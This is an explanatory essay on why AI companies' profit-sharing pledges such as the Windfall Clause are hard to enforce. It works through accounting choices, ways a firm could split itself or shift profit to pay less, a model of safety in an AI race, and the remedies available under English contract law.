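# Why profit-sharing pledges by AI firms are hard to enforce

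## What a profit-sharing pledge promises, and how profit is measured

A profit-sharing pledge is a commitment by a firm to give part of its profits, revenue or shares to public purposes. It may be legally binding or only a statement of intent. In the AI industry, the idea grew out of a worry about who will collect the gains. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2021 that it would be "a failure" if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya et al., 2023) quotes that remark and describes three ways to spread the money: philanthropy, taxation, and a binding promise that firms make in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) had already set out such a promise, under which a firm would give away a large share of any profits above roughly 1% of the world's annual economic output.

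Since then, firms have mostly offered shares. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was floating a 5% stake in leading AI companies for a US sovereign fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, also described a $1 billion grantmaking commitment by the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and a promise by Elon Musk to donate some shares of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. They found that the companies had not settled how their schemes would work, how open they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

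AI firms are now valued so highly that a small difference in the wording of a pledge can be worth billions of dollars. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, 19 November 2026. Five per cent of that is about $87 billion. The same article put SpaceX's market value at about $1.95 trillion. OpenAI, still private, most recently sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

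The wording of a profit-sharing pledge matters because the firm that owes the money also keeps the accounts, chooses its own corporate structure and decides when to spend and when to sell. If the pledge is loosely drafted, the firm can shrink or postpone a payment without openly breaking its word. No public evidence shows that an AI firm has done this with a profit pledge in force.

### The parts of a pledge

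If a firm announces that it will give a tenth of its profits to the public, nobody could calculate a payment from that announcement alone.

The drafter still has to say whether only the company that signed owes the money, or its subsidiaries and parent company do too. The drafter also has to choose the base, which is the quantity the pledge takes a share of. O'Keefe and colleagues use profit before income tax. They also consider market value, which managers would find harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, though a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also suggest a pledge of newly issued shares, which dilutes the existing shareholders and so passes part of every future profit to the recipient.

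A threshold is the level of the base above which a payment falls due, and the rate can apply either to only the amount above it or to the whole base. Suppose the threshold is $10 million and the rate is 10%. If the rate is marginal, as in an income tax, a firm with $12 million of profit owes 10% of the $2 million above the threshold, or $200,000, and keeps 90 cents of each further dollar. If the rate applies to the whole profit once the firm crosses the threshold, the same firm owes $1.2 million. A firm just under $10 million would then have to reach about $11.1 million before its shareholders were any better off. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against such sudden jumps because they give a firm near the threshold a clear motive to hold its profit down.

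A pledge also needs to state the period over which profit is measured. Most readers would assume a year, but a pledge could instead count profits cumulatively from the date of signing. It could also let a firm deduct early losses from later profits, which might delay the first payment by years for an AI firm with a long record of losses.

Pledges also differ in who receives the money and who can enforce the promise. The Windfall Clause pays a separate body, the "distributor", which is also the other party to the contract and so holds rights under it. Anthropic's fund, by contrast, is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Corporate law gives outsiders little help, because only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic notes in *The long term benefit trust*, an account of its board arrangements. The people who lose when a firm underpays are usually outsiders,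 and they can do little more than complain unless the pledge gives somebody a contractual right.

### From revenue to cash

Profit is what remains after a firm subtracts its costs, and there are several reasonable measures of it, depending on which costs are subtracted. *Income statement building blocks*, a staff guide for small businesses from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the usual order, from revenue to gross profit, operating profit and finally net income.

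Alder, an invented software firm, has revenue of $100 million in a year. Running the computers that serve its customers costs $40 million, which leaves a gross profit of $60 million. Operating expenses are another $45 million: $25 million for salaries, research and rent, $10 million for pay in shares, and $10 million for depreciation, which is this year's portion of the cost of servers Alder bought earlier. Operating profit is therefore $15 million. After $3 million of interest and $3 million of income tax, net profit is $9 million.

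If every customer paid on time, Alder's bank balance fell by $11 million over the year. Neither the shares nor the depreciation took cash out of the firm, so its operations brought in $29 million, but it spent $40 million on new servers in December. The servers barely reduce this year's profit because most of their cost will be deducted from the profits of later years, as depreciation.

Many firms also publish an adjusted profit, which leaves out whichever costs the firm chooses, often share-based pay. By that measure, Alder made $25 million.

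| Base | Alder's figure | Payment under a 10% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $10 million |
| Gross profit | $60 million | $6 million |
| Adjusted profit | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Operating profit | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| Profit before tax | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| Net profit | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Cash flow after investment | –$11 million | nothing |

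Every figure in the table is calculated honestly. A pledge of "10% of profits" could refer to any of the five in the middle, the largest of which is more than six times the smallest.

Some of the subtractions, such as Alder's rent and electricity, can be added up almost entirely from invoices. Others depend on management's judgement. Alder's older servers cost $50 million, and it expects them to last five years. If its managers decided on four, depreciation would rise to $12.5 million and profit before tax would drop from $12 million to $9.5 million, even though nothing in the business had changed. Managers also estimate what the staff's shares were worth, how much to set aside for a lawsuit, and how much of a three-year contract counts as revenue this year. The SEC staff point out that even the tax line is an estimate. An auditor can object to an unreasonable judgement, but a firm usually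 has a range of reasonable ones to choose from.

Terms for profit can also be loosely defined. BDO's *The clock is ticking* (2026), a guide from an accounting firm, describes a manufacturer whose managers calculated "operating profit" by leaving out whatever they thought unrepresentative of the underlying business. The older international accounting standard had very few rules on this. A new one, IFRS 18, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires an operating profit line that contains all operating income and expenses. Companies must also disclose information in their notes about the performance measures their managers have defined. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, expects this to bring more discipline to the use of those measures. American companies generally report under different rules, so the new definition would apply to a pledge by Anthropic or OpenAI only if the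 drafter copied it into the text.

### One company or the whole group

A large firm is usually a consolidated group, meaning a parent company and all the companies it controls, which publish accounts as if they were one firm. Suppose Alder has a sister company under the same parent. Alder transfers its software to the sister, then pays $12 million a year to use it. Alder's profit before tax falls to zero and the sister's rises by $12 million. The group's profit stays the same because payments between its members cancel out in the consolidated accounts. The public now gets nothing if Alder alone made the pledge, but the transfer has no effect on a pledge based on the parent's consolidated accounts.

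O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using consolidated profits and stating in the contract that it covers the signatory's affiliates. A careful drafter would want both, because a company's consolidated accounts include its subsidiaries but not its parent or its parent's other subsidiaries, and they usually exclude businesses in which it holds a minority stake. So it matters a good deal which company in the group signs.

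### Four ways to pay less

A firm can pay less without refusing to pay by choosing a favourable measure of profit, moving profit outside the entity that owes the money, postponing profit, or keeping it below the threshold at which payments begin.

The easiest way for a firm to reduce what it owes is to choose a favorable measure of profit. If the pledge refers only to "profits", Alder can use net profit and owe a quarter less than it would on profit before tax. Moving profit to another company in the group takes some restructuring, as with the software transfer. The prices the companies charge each other then determine which of them records the profit.

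Delaying a payment lowers its cost to the payer. At 10% a year, which O'Keefe and colleagues take as roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms, a payment due in ten years costs only about 39 cents on the dollar in today's money. If a pledge's threshold applies separately to each year, delaying profit can also eliminate a payment. Under the marginal pledge described earlier, 10% of profit above $10 million, Alder owes $200,000 if it earns $12 million one year and $8 million the next. If it can shift $2 million of profit from the first year to the second, it earns $10 million in each and owes nothing.

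A firm with profits close to the threshold can also get below it by spending more. O'Keefe and colleagues give unnecessary capital expenditure as an example. Advertising would reduce profit faster, because its whole cost is normally deducted at once, while the cost of a server is deducted over several years.

How the law would regard a firm's attempt to pay less depends on the method. The firm is planning lawfully if it arranges its business, within the terms of the pledge, so that it owes less. It is evading the pledge if it conceals or misstates facts to hide a sum it already owes, for instance by recording a December sale in January. It is openly breaching the pledge if it fails to pay a sum it does not dispute.

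Open breach is easy to recognise, but planning and evasion are harder because ordinary business decisions can look the same in the accounts. Alder may have shortened the estimated life of its servers because new chips had made them obsolete. AI firms buy enormous numbers of computers because they need them, and they pay staff in shares because their rivals do. A sale recorded in the wrong year may be a clerk's mistake. If a pledge forbids a step only when the firm takes it to avoid paying, the beneficiaries have to prove that this was the managers' motive.

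### What a tax has that a pledge lacks

Tax authorities face the same four manoeuvres, and legislatures have given them powers to counter them. The US Internal Revenue Service can demand a company's books and question its staff. It can reallocate income between companies under common control when the prices they charge each other look wrong, and it can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose apart from saving tax. It can also charge penalties and interest. Many other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority act against schemes that legislators did not foresee.

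A pledge does not automatically let the distributor inspect the firm's ledgers, reprice a payment between sister companies or charge interest on a late transfer. The text has to grant those powers, and the firm has to agree to them. Contract law supplies a few defaults, but only if the pledge is legally binding. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the duty to perform contracts in good faith and to the rules on fraudulent conveyance, which let creditors challenge transfers meant to put assets out of their reach.

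Tax also has weaknesses. A government can tax profits only if they have some connection with its own territory or companies, whereas a contract can cover the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that tax revenue mainly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. Seger and colleagues report a concern that taxation may fall short if a few AI laboratories capture monopoly profits, though they are no more confident about ordinary philanthropy, which they call inconsistent.

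### Reputation in place of a court

This attention to drafting may misjudge how companies behave, since firms keep many promises that no court would enforce because breaking them would hurt the business in other ways. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, a pledge might earn an AI firm goodwill among customers, help it hire researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and lower the risk that governments will tax it heavily or seize its assets. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though other differences between the firms probably explain some of that large gap. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that announcing a pledge before a listing helps buyers "know what they're buying". Shareholders who bought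 on those terms have less reason to resent the payments.

Google set a precedent in the same industry when it filed to go public in 2004. It said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation. The wording was vague, but O'Keefe and colleagues record that Google followed through in 2005.

Still, Google's promise was small and came due quickly. A pledge on very large future profits might not fall due for decades, and by then the firm will have enjoyed most of the goodwill and will have less to gain by paying. O'Keefe and colleagues count this timing as a reason for firms to sign, since the benefits arrive before the costs. Reputational damage also depends on people noticing. A flat refusal to pay would make headlines, but shortening a server's expected life from five years to four would probably pass without comment, and in Alder's case that change alone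 removes a fifth of the payment.

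## The Windfall Clause: how splitting a firm or delaying income shrinks the payment

The Windfall Clause has a formula, so one can calculate how much a firm could save by changing its structure or the timing of its profits. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a firm keep its profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share the rest with all of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, turned this idea into a formula in a short 2019 paper and published the full report the next year.

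Instead of a fixed ceiling they used a share of gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, because a profit that looks enormous today may look modest in a much larger economy. A signatory compares its annual consolidated profit before tax with that year's GWP and pays a rising marginal rate:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the bracket |
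|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The authors offer this schedule only as an illustration. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expects GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The 1% rate then starts at $268 billion of profit and the 20% rate at $2.68 trillion. The firm owes:

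- nothing on its first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the firm's profit and more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

The promise costs far less when a firm signs it than when the payments fall due. Suppose that in 2019 a firm had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and would then owe the same sum every year for ever. O’Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (They take off 10% for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.) The managers who sign therefore give up about a year or two of generous philanthropy, while their successors may owe hundreds of billions of dollars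 a year and have a strong incentive to find ways to pay less.

### What Nvidia would owe

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. It made about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129% of gross world product. Apple came second and fell short of the 0.1% threshold.

The AI boom has since pushed the profits of Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI firms use, past the same threshold. Nvidia has not signed a Windfall Clause, but its accounts show how the schedule would work at today's profits. NVIDIA (2026) reported $141.4 billion of profit before tax for the six months to 26 July 2026. GWP for 2026 is not yet known, but if we assume a round $125 trillion, the 1% rate starts at $125 billion, which Nvidia passed in half a year. Its half-year profit would exceed the threshold at any GWP below $141 trillion.

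In the following quarter, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion. If its profit before tax was the same, and the last quarter of the financial year matches it, the year's total will be about $296 billion. Nvidia would owe 1% of the $171 billion above the threshold, or $1.7 billion. That is about 0.6% of its profit, whereas a typical large American company already gives away around 1%, according to a survey that O'Keefe and colleagues cite. The 20% rate would begin at $1.25 trillion, more than four times Nvidia's profit.

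Whether Nvidia's half-year profit passes the threshold already depends on how profit is defined. The figure includes $23.7 billion of gains on shares in other companies. Without them, it would have been $117.7 billion, which is below the threshold. Those gains would add only $237 million to the full-year payment, but in the 20% bracket they would add $4.7 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket so that a signatory would get used to paying while the sums were small. A record of payments would also make it harder for the firm to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. They thought it unlikely that a firm's profits would jump quickly from the 0% bracket to the 20% one. Nvidia's operating profit in those six months was more than double that of a year earlier. If its profit kept growing at that rate, which few firms manage for long, it would pass through the whole 1%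 bracket in a little under three years.

### What the formula should achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues set six requirements for the formula. Payments should grow with the world economy, be large enough to relieve the problems AI causes, and start low before any windfall. They should also leave a signatory able to invest and to compete with firms that have not signed.

The remaining requirements, transparency and incentive alignment, bear most directly on evasion. Transparency means outsiders can easily work out what a firm owes and check that it has paid. *The Windfall Clause* argues that its schedule does well on this, since most people already understand tax brackets and a body such as the World Bank could supply the figure for GWP. But applying the brackets is only the last step of the calculation, and the firm's profit is much harder for outsiders to check.

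Incentive alignment means that a signatory should always be better off earning more. The schedule meets this requirement, because the firm keeps at least 50 cents of every extra dollar and the total payment never jumps. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a smooth rise makes it harder for a firm to decide when to start evading. But the marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20% at a single point, so the firm owes twenty times as much on a dollar of profit just above that point as on a dollar just below it. So although a firm has no reason to earn less, it has a strong reason to have the same profit counted in another company or another year.

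### Splitting one firm into two

Suppose the firm in the 2060 example splits into two companies that each earn $2.5 trillion. Each owes nothing on its first $268 billion and 1% of the other $2.232 trillion, or $22.32 billion. Neither reaches $2.68 trillion, where the 20% rate begins. Together they owe $44.64 billion, 91% less than the $488.12 billion the single firm would owe, even though their combined profit is still $5 trillion.

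The payment falls because each company starts again at the bottom of the schedule. The single firm paid 20% on its top $2.32 trillion. After the split, $268 billion of that money falls in the second company's 0% bracket and the rest is charged at 1%. If the firm split into 19 equal companies, each would earn about $263 billion and owe nothing. Under a flat rate of 10% on all profit, the public would receive $500 billion however many companies there were.

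A firm can split without an outside buyer through a spin-off, in which it puts part of its business into a new company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders then own both companies, and neither company controls the other.

Splitting a firm might reduce its total profits. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to favour large companies, which can reuse data and skills from one task in the next. Under their schedule, however, shareholders would still gain from a split unless it reduced combined profits by more than about $448 billion a year, or 9%.

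The payment would fall just as far if a competition authority ordered the break-up, or if the industry had never been concentrated. Five rival firms with profits of $1 trillion each would owe $36.6 billion in total. This is partly deliberate, because O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly worried about one firm, or a handful, capturing most of the gains from AI, and the steep brackets suit that case. But the schedule therefore raises very little from an AI boom whose profits are spread over several companies, and a split made to avoid payment can look much like ordinary competition.

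### Moving profit into the next year

The brackets also reset every year. Suppose the firm earns $5 trillion in one year and $1 trillion in the next, while GWP stays at $268 trillion. It owes $488.12 billion for the first year. For the second, it owes 1% of the $732 billion it earned above the $268 billion threshold, or $7.32 billion, for a total of $495.44 billion over the two years.

If the firm can move $2 trillion of profit from the first year to the second, it earns $3 trillion in each. Each year it then owes $24.12 billion from the 1% bracket and $64 billion from the 20% bracket, which applies to the $320 billion above $2.68 trillion. The total is $88.12 billion a year, or $176.24 billion over the two years, 64% less than it would owe without the shift.

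| Arrangement | Profit charged at 1% | Profit charged at 20% | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm earns $5 trillion in a year | $2.412 trillion | $2.32 trillion | $488.12 billion |
| Two firms earn $2.5 trillion each in a year | $4.464 trillion | nothing | $44.64 billion |
| One firm earns $5 trillion, then $1 trillion | $3.144 trillion | $2.32 trillion | $495.44 billion |
| One firm earns $3 trillion in each of two years | $4.824 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $176.24 billion |

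A firm would struggle to move 40% of a year's profit through bookkeeping alone, but smaller shifts also save money. Each dollar moved from the 20% bracket in one year to the 1% bracket in another saves the firm 19 cents, so delaying $100 billion in profit could save $19 billion. A firm might delay profit by bringing forward next year's spending, or by having customers take delivery in January instead of December.

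Delay saves even more when the world economy is growing fast, because the brackets widen with GWP. If GWP were 10% larger in the second year, the firm would owe about $37 billion on that year's $3 trillion instead of $88 billion. The link to GWP keeps the clause aimed at exceptional profits, but it also means a firm gains by waiting during the kind of rapid growth the clause was designed for.

An honest firm with uneven profits might see this as unfair, because it would pay nearly three times as much as a steadier firm with the same total profit over the two years.

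### How the authors would stop firms escaping

O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and recommended consolidated accounts, which prevent a firm from reducing its payment by splitting within its group. But after a spin-off, no parent controls both halves, so the contract's terms would have to bind the new company as well.

*The Windfall Clause* also considers a firm that sells its AI business to a company that has not signed. If the business is worth $3 trillion in future profits and the clause would take two-thirds, the shareholders would keep $1 trillion by not selling. (The example is simplified, as the illustrative schedule never takes more than half.) To be no worse off, they would need a sale price of at least $3 trillion, not $1 trillion, because the price itself counts as profit and the clause would take two-thirds of that too.

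This is a good argument against worrying about cash sales. It may even understate the case, because under the bracket system a sale would put many years of income into one year and push more of it into the higher brackets. The argument does not cover a spin-off, in which nobody pays for the new company. Under American accounting rules, the parent generally records no gain when it gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders, so there would be no gain for the clause to take a share of.

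A firm might also pay out its profits as dividends before it meets the obligation. *The Windfall Clause* argues that this would be illegal, since a company may pay dividends only out of what is left after its liabilities. This holds only if the pledge is legally binding when the money falls due.

*The Windfall Clause* leaves the choice of accounting methods for later, but notes that firms should be able to reinvest prudently without penalty. This is sensible because a signatory earning windfall profits would account for a good part of the world's investment. However, any allowance for reinvestment would also give the firm another way to postpone its profits.

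In the 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues already worried about contractual loopholes and "strategic accounting practices", and in the full report they expect that other ways to escape the obligation remain. They add that any firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might defeat lawsuits or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest that the firm should pay the distributor's legal fees, and even that the distributor should have access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Their legal appendix argues that the clause would be binding and that shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge it. The appendix mostly deals with shareholders who want to stop a payment, and offers little help to a distributor who suspects that a payment was too small.

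Firms that never sign the clause could offer investors a higher return, because no part of a windfall would go to the public, so new money might flow to them instead of to signatories. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. Their best answer is to pay the distributor in shares instead of cash, which would let a signatory issue new shares with a prior claim on its profits. They admit that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives. The advantage of not signing also makes splitting a firm more attractive, since a spun-off company that the clause does not bind could raise money on better terms than its former parent.

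### A safer race, if the winner pays

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that, besides raising money, the clause could make firms more careful. They build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to develop AI powerful enough to transform society, and each can go faster by neglecting safety.

Every firm in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The firm whose capability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Enmity measures how much a firm minds losing. A firm with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, while a firm with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

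The leader's level of safety depends on the firm behind it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the runner-up can catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to the runner-up, because it would get the whole prize but have only a 20% chance of surviving. Staying behind is also worth 0.2, because a rival's victory is worth half the prize and has a 40% chance of ending well. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, or 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

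Now suppose that every firm has promised to give away a share τ of the prize if it wins. Winning brings in less, and losing hurts less, because some of the money goes to causes that the loser also values. In the model this has the same effect as multiplying enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d describes how much firms dislike the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Lower enmity lets the leader be safer. In their main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that both firms gain from pledging the entire prize as long as d is no higher than 0.4. They also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

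These results assume that every rival signs and that the winner pays in full. The model contains no evasion, but its formula can show what happens when firms expect a smaller payment. With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and d at 0.4, the leader's safety is as follows:

| Share of the prize that firms expect the winner to give away | Chance that the winner avoids disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
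| 0.9%, as when the $5 trillion firm splits in two | 40.2% |
| 9.8%, as when the $5 trillion firm stays whole | 42.6% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 72% or more | 100% |

Even full payment under the illustrative schedule would barely change the race, because large gains in safety require much larger pledges. If firms expected the winner to cut a 50% pledge by 91%, as the split does, it would have the effect of a 4.6% pledge, and the chance of avoiding disaster would drop from 64% to 41%. If the runner-up expected the leader to pay in full but planned to avoid paying if it won, a 50% pledge would raise the leader's safety to only 44%, because winning would again be worth the whole prize to the runner-up.

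Bova and colleagues recognise that the largest threat to the clause's credibility is doubt about whether others will pay. They propose that the clause take effect only once all competitors have signed, and they find that firms rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. But that finding concerns firms that are still racing. Once a firm has won, the danger that made the pledge worthwhile has passed, so it can pay less without making itself less safe.

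*The Windfall Clause* replies that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. If this is right, firms should want strict terms on splitting a firm and delaying income before anyone knows who will win.

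## What a court could do if a firm broke a Windfall Clause

If a firm earned a windfall, published accounts that showed it, and then refused to pay, the clause would be easy for a court to enforce. The distributor could calculate the sum owed from the accounts, and a judge could order the firm to pay it.

The contract is harder to enforce if the firm breaks it before the windfall arrives. A firm that expects a windfall has most to gain by escaping then, when nobody outside can say how much the distributor stands to lose. A judge would have two main remedies, damages and specific performance (a court order to do what the contract promised). O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about American law, but companies around the world choose English law for their contracts, and under English law both remedies might give the distributor very little.

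### What a lost chance is worth

For breach of contract, courts usually award expectation damages, which aim to leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had kept its promise. For a distributor, that means the value of the payments it will not receive.

English judges limit damages in two ways. Both sides must have been able to see, when they signed, that this kind of loss was "not unlikely" to follow from a breach. When the loss depends on events that may never happen, the judge estimates how likely they were and awards that fraction of the money, or nothing if the chance is no more than "remote speculation".

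Suppose an AI firm called Cedar has signed a Windfall Clause and is developing a system that might bring in a windfall. If it does, Cedar will owe payments worth $500 billion in today's money. Cedar's managers put the chance of a windfall at 80%, so they expect the clause to cost the firm $400 billion. If Cedar broke the clause now, a judge who put the chance at 1% would award the distributor $5 billion, and a judge who thought the windfall too speculative would award nothing.

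A judge could easily settle on a figure that low. The distributor has to prove its case, and most of the evidence is in Cedar's messages and test results. Expert witnesses would contradict each other about the future of AI. The claim that one company will soon earn more than 1% of everything the world produces may also sound absurd until it happens. Cedar's lawyers could quote O'Keefe and colleagues, who call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and argue that directors may lawfully sign because the expected cost is so small. If a windfall looks unlikely at signing, the directors are safer, but the distributor's claim for damages is weaker.

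Judges have more reason to take such a claim seriously now than in 2020, because Nvidia already earns enough to owe a small first payment under the clause's schedule. Delay may also help the distributor, because English judges normally value a loss at the date of the breach but sometimes consider later events. If the windfall arrived before the trial ended, the award could be far larger.

### Why a judge might not order the firm to perform

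A court could order specific performance, which would require Cedar to keep the contract and pay the agreed share of whatever it later earned. The judge would not have to forecast anything. But English judges have discretion over this remedy and might refuse it.

If the distributor gave nothing in exchange, Cedar was promising a gift. Cedar could still have bound itself by signing a deed, a formal document that is binding even when only one side makes a promise. The distributor could then claim damages, but English courts do not order specific performance for someone who gave nothing in return.

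Judges also refuse to order a firm to keep its promise when they think damages would be adequate, and they usually think so when the promise was to pay money. With a Windfall Clause, a judge might refuse for that reason and then award almost nothing in damages. English courts have sometimes avoided that result. In *Beswick v Beswick*, a 1967 case, a man had taken over his uncle's coal business and promised in return to pay the uncle's widow £5 a week. When he stopped paying, the House of Lords ordered him to resume, because the uncle's estate had lost nothing and could have won only token damages. A distributor could cite that case if it had given something in return for the promise, as the uncle had.

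A judge also will not order Cedar to break a contract with an outsider who dealt with it honestly, even if Cedar sold the technology under that contract.

### Selling to a company that never signed

Cedar's managers decide to sell a permanent, exclusive licence for the new system to Rowan, a company that has not signed a Windfall Clause, for a lump sum of $50 billion. Cedar's largest shareholders also own much of Rowan. A low price would normally hurt a signatory's shareholders, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, but these shareholders will collect the rest of the value through Rowan. Cedar's other shareholders could complain about the price, but they would have to prove what the system was worth.

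Cedar makes another $20 billion of profit that year, for a total of $70 billion. That is well below the roughly $125 billion at which payments would start today, so Cedar owes nothing.

The distributor could have asked a court for an injunction to block the sale had it known in advance, but it learns of the deal from a press release. When it sues, it has to rely on a term requiring Cedar to act in good faith, unless the contract forbids such sales outright. The drafter should have included a good-faith term, because English judges do not generally imply one. The distributor must then prove what the system was worth on the day of the sale, that this was enough to trigger payments, and that Cedar's managers knew it or should have known. The managers reply that they sold an unproven product at a fair price. If they spoke more frankly in person, there is no record of it.

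To get the technology back, the distributor also needs an order against Rowan, which a judge could make if Rowan were a sham. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell a house transferred it to a company he controlled, and the judge ordered both to complete the sale. But Rowan is a real business whose managers believed Cedar's account, so the judge lets it keep the licence.

English insolvency law has its own rules on fraudulent conveyance, but they apply only if the debtor received far too little for what it gave away. A judge who thinks a windfall is unlikely will probably consider $50 billion a generous price, and may doubt that the distributor is a creditor. If Rowan has already resold the technology, the law also protects a buyer who acted in good faith.

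The remaining remedy is damages. The judge estimates a 1% chance of a windfall and awards $5 billion. Two years later, Rowan earns the windfall and owes the public nothing because it never made a pledge.

### When breach is cheaper than payment

An efficient breach is one that costs the firm less than keeping the contract. If Cedar keeps its promise, it expects to pay P. If it breaks the promise, it pays its legal fees, L, and it also has a chance, q, of losing in court and paying an award, A. Breach is cheaper when

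q × A + L < P

For Cedar, P is $400 billion. Suppose its legal fees would be $1 billion.

| Chance that Cedar loses | Award if it loses | Expected cost of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Nothing | $1 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 50% | $400 billion | $201 billion |
| 90% | $400 billion | $361 billion |
| 50% | $800 billion | $401 billion |

Cedar can expect to save money by breaching in every row but the last. If the award were $5 billion, it would save money even if it were certain to lose. If the award were $400 billion, the whole of the distributor's loss, breach would still be worthwhile unless Cedar thought its chance of losing was at least 99.75%. If that chance were 50%, the award would have to be at least $798 billion, about twice the loss, to make breach not worthwhile. But English judges award damages for breach of contract to compensate the claimant, not to punish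 the firm, so they would not double the figure. A firm with any real prospect of winning, or of nobody noticing the breach, can therefore expect to save money by breaching.

The calculation leaves out the damage to Cedar's reputation. If its shares were worth $1.75 trillion, a fall of about 23% would cancel the saving in the second row. A flagrant breach might conceivably cause a fall that large, but a licence deal that looks like ordinary business probably would not.

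### Possible repairs

Cedar and the distributor could agree in advance that a panel of named experts, not a judge, would decide what the lost payments were worth. English courts rarely overturn such decisions. But Cedar has to approve the panel and would want experts who doubt that a windfall is likely. If three experts put the chance of a windfall at 1%, 10% and 60%, the distributor would get $50 billion if the contract used the middle estimate and about $118 billion if it used the average. Experts who forecast well when the contract is signed may no longer know the field well twenty years later. Cedar also knows more about its own systems than the experts do, so it can choose to breach when their estimate is likely to be too low.

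The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, which might stop Cedar from arguing otherwise in court. English judges have enforced such statements mostly in disputes over whether a customer relied on a seller's advice, and they might not do the same for a forecast about AI.

Judges might also treat the statement as a penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a term is an unenforceable penalty if the burden it puts on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other side. A judge might balk at awarding hundreds of billions to a body that would probably have received nothing if Cedar had kept its word. The distributor could reasonably reply that the statement names no sum of money, unlike most terms that judges have rejected as penalties. But without a sum, the statement would achieve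 little, because the judge could accept that a windfall was realistic, put the chance at 1%, and award only $5 billion.

The objection that the promise was a gift is easier to overcome, because the distributor can promise something in return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could publicise the firm's philanthropy and set up charitable programmes. A judge could still decide that damages were adequate, or that an honest buyer should keep the technology. The contract could name specific performance as the main remedy, but English judges have discretion over whether to order it and would not be bound by that term.

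Cedar could instead promise shares of a special class that nobody can buy elsewhere. English courts often order a party to deliver shares in a private company for this reason, whereas a claimant can buy a listed company's ordinary shares on the stock market. Creating a new class may mean amending the company's charter. A more serious problem is that Cedar's shares would be worth much less once it had sold its best technology cheaply to Rowan.

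### Outspending the distributor

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that even a well-drafted clause might not survive a legal challenge from the firm. He wrote that a firm with profits of $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. If the drafters had $10 million to make the contract watertight, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike acknowledged that he had made these numbers up. Under the illustrative schedule, with gross world product at $125 trillion, the firm would owe only about $2 trillion, but it could still rationally outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one.

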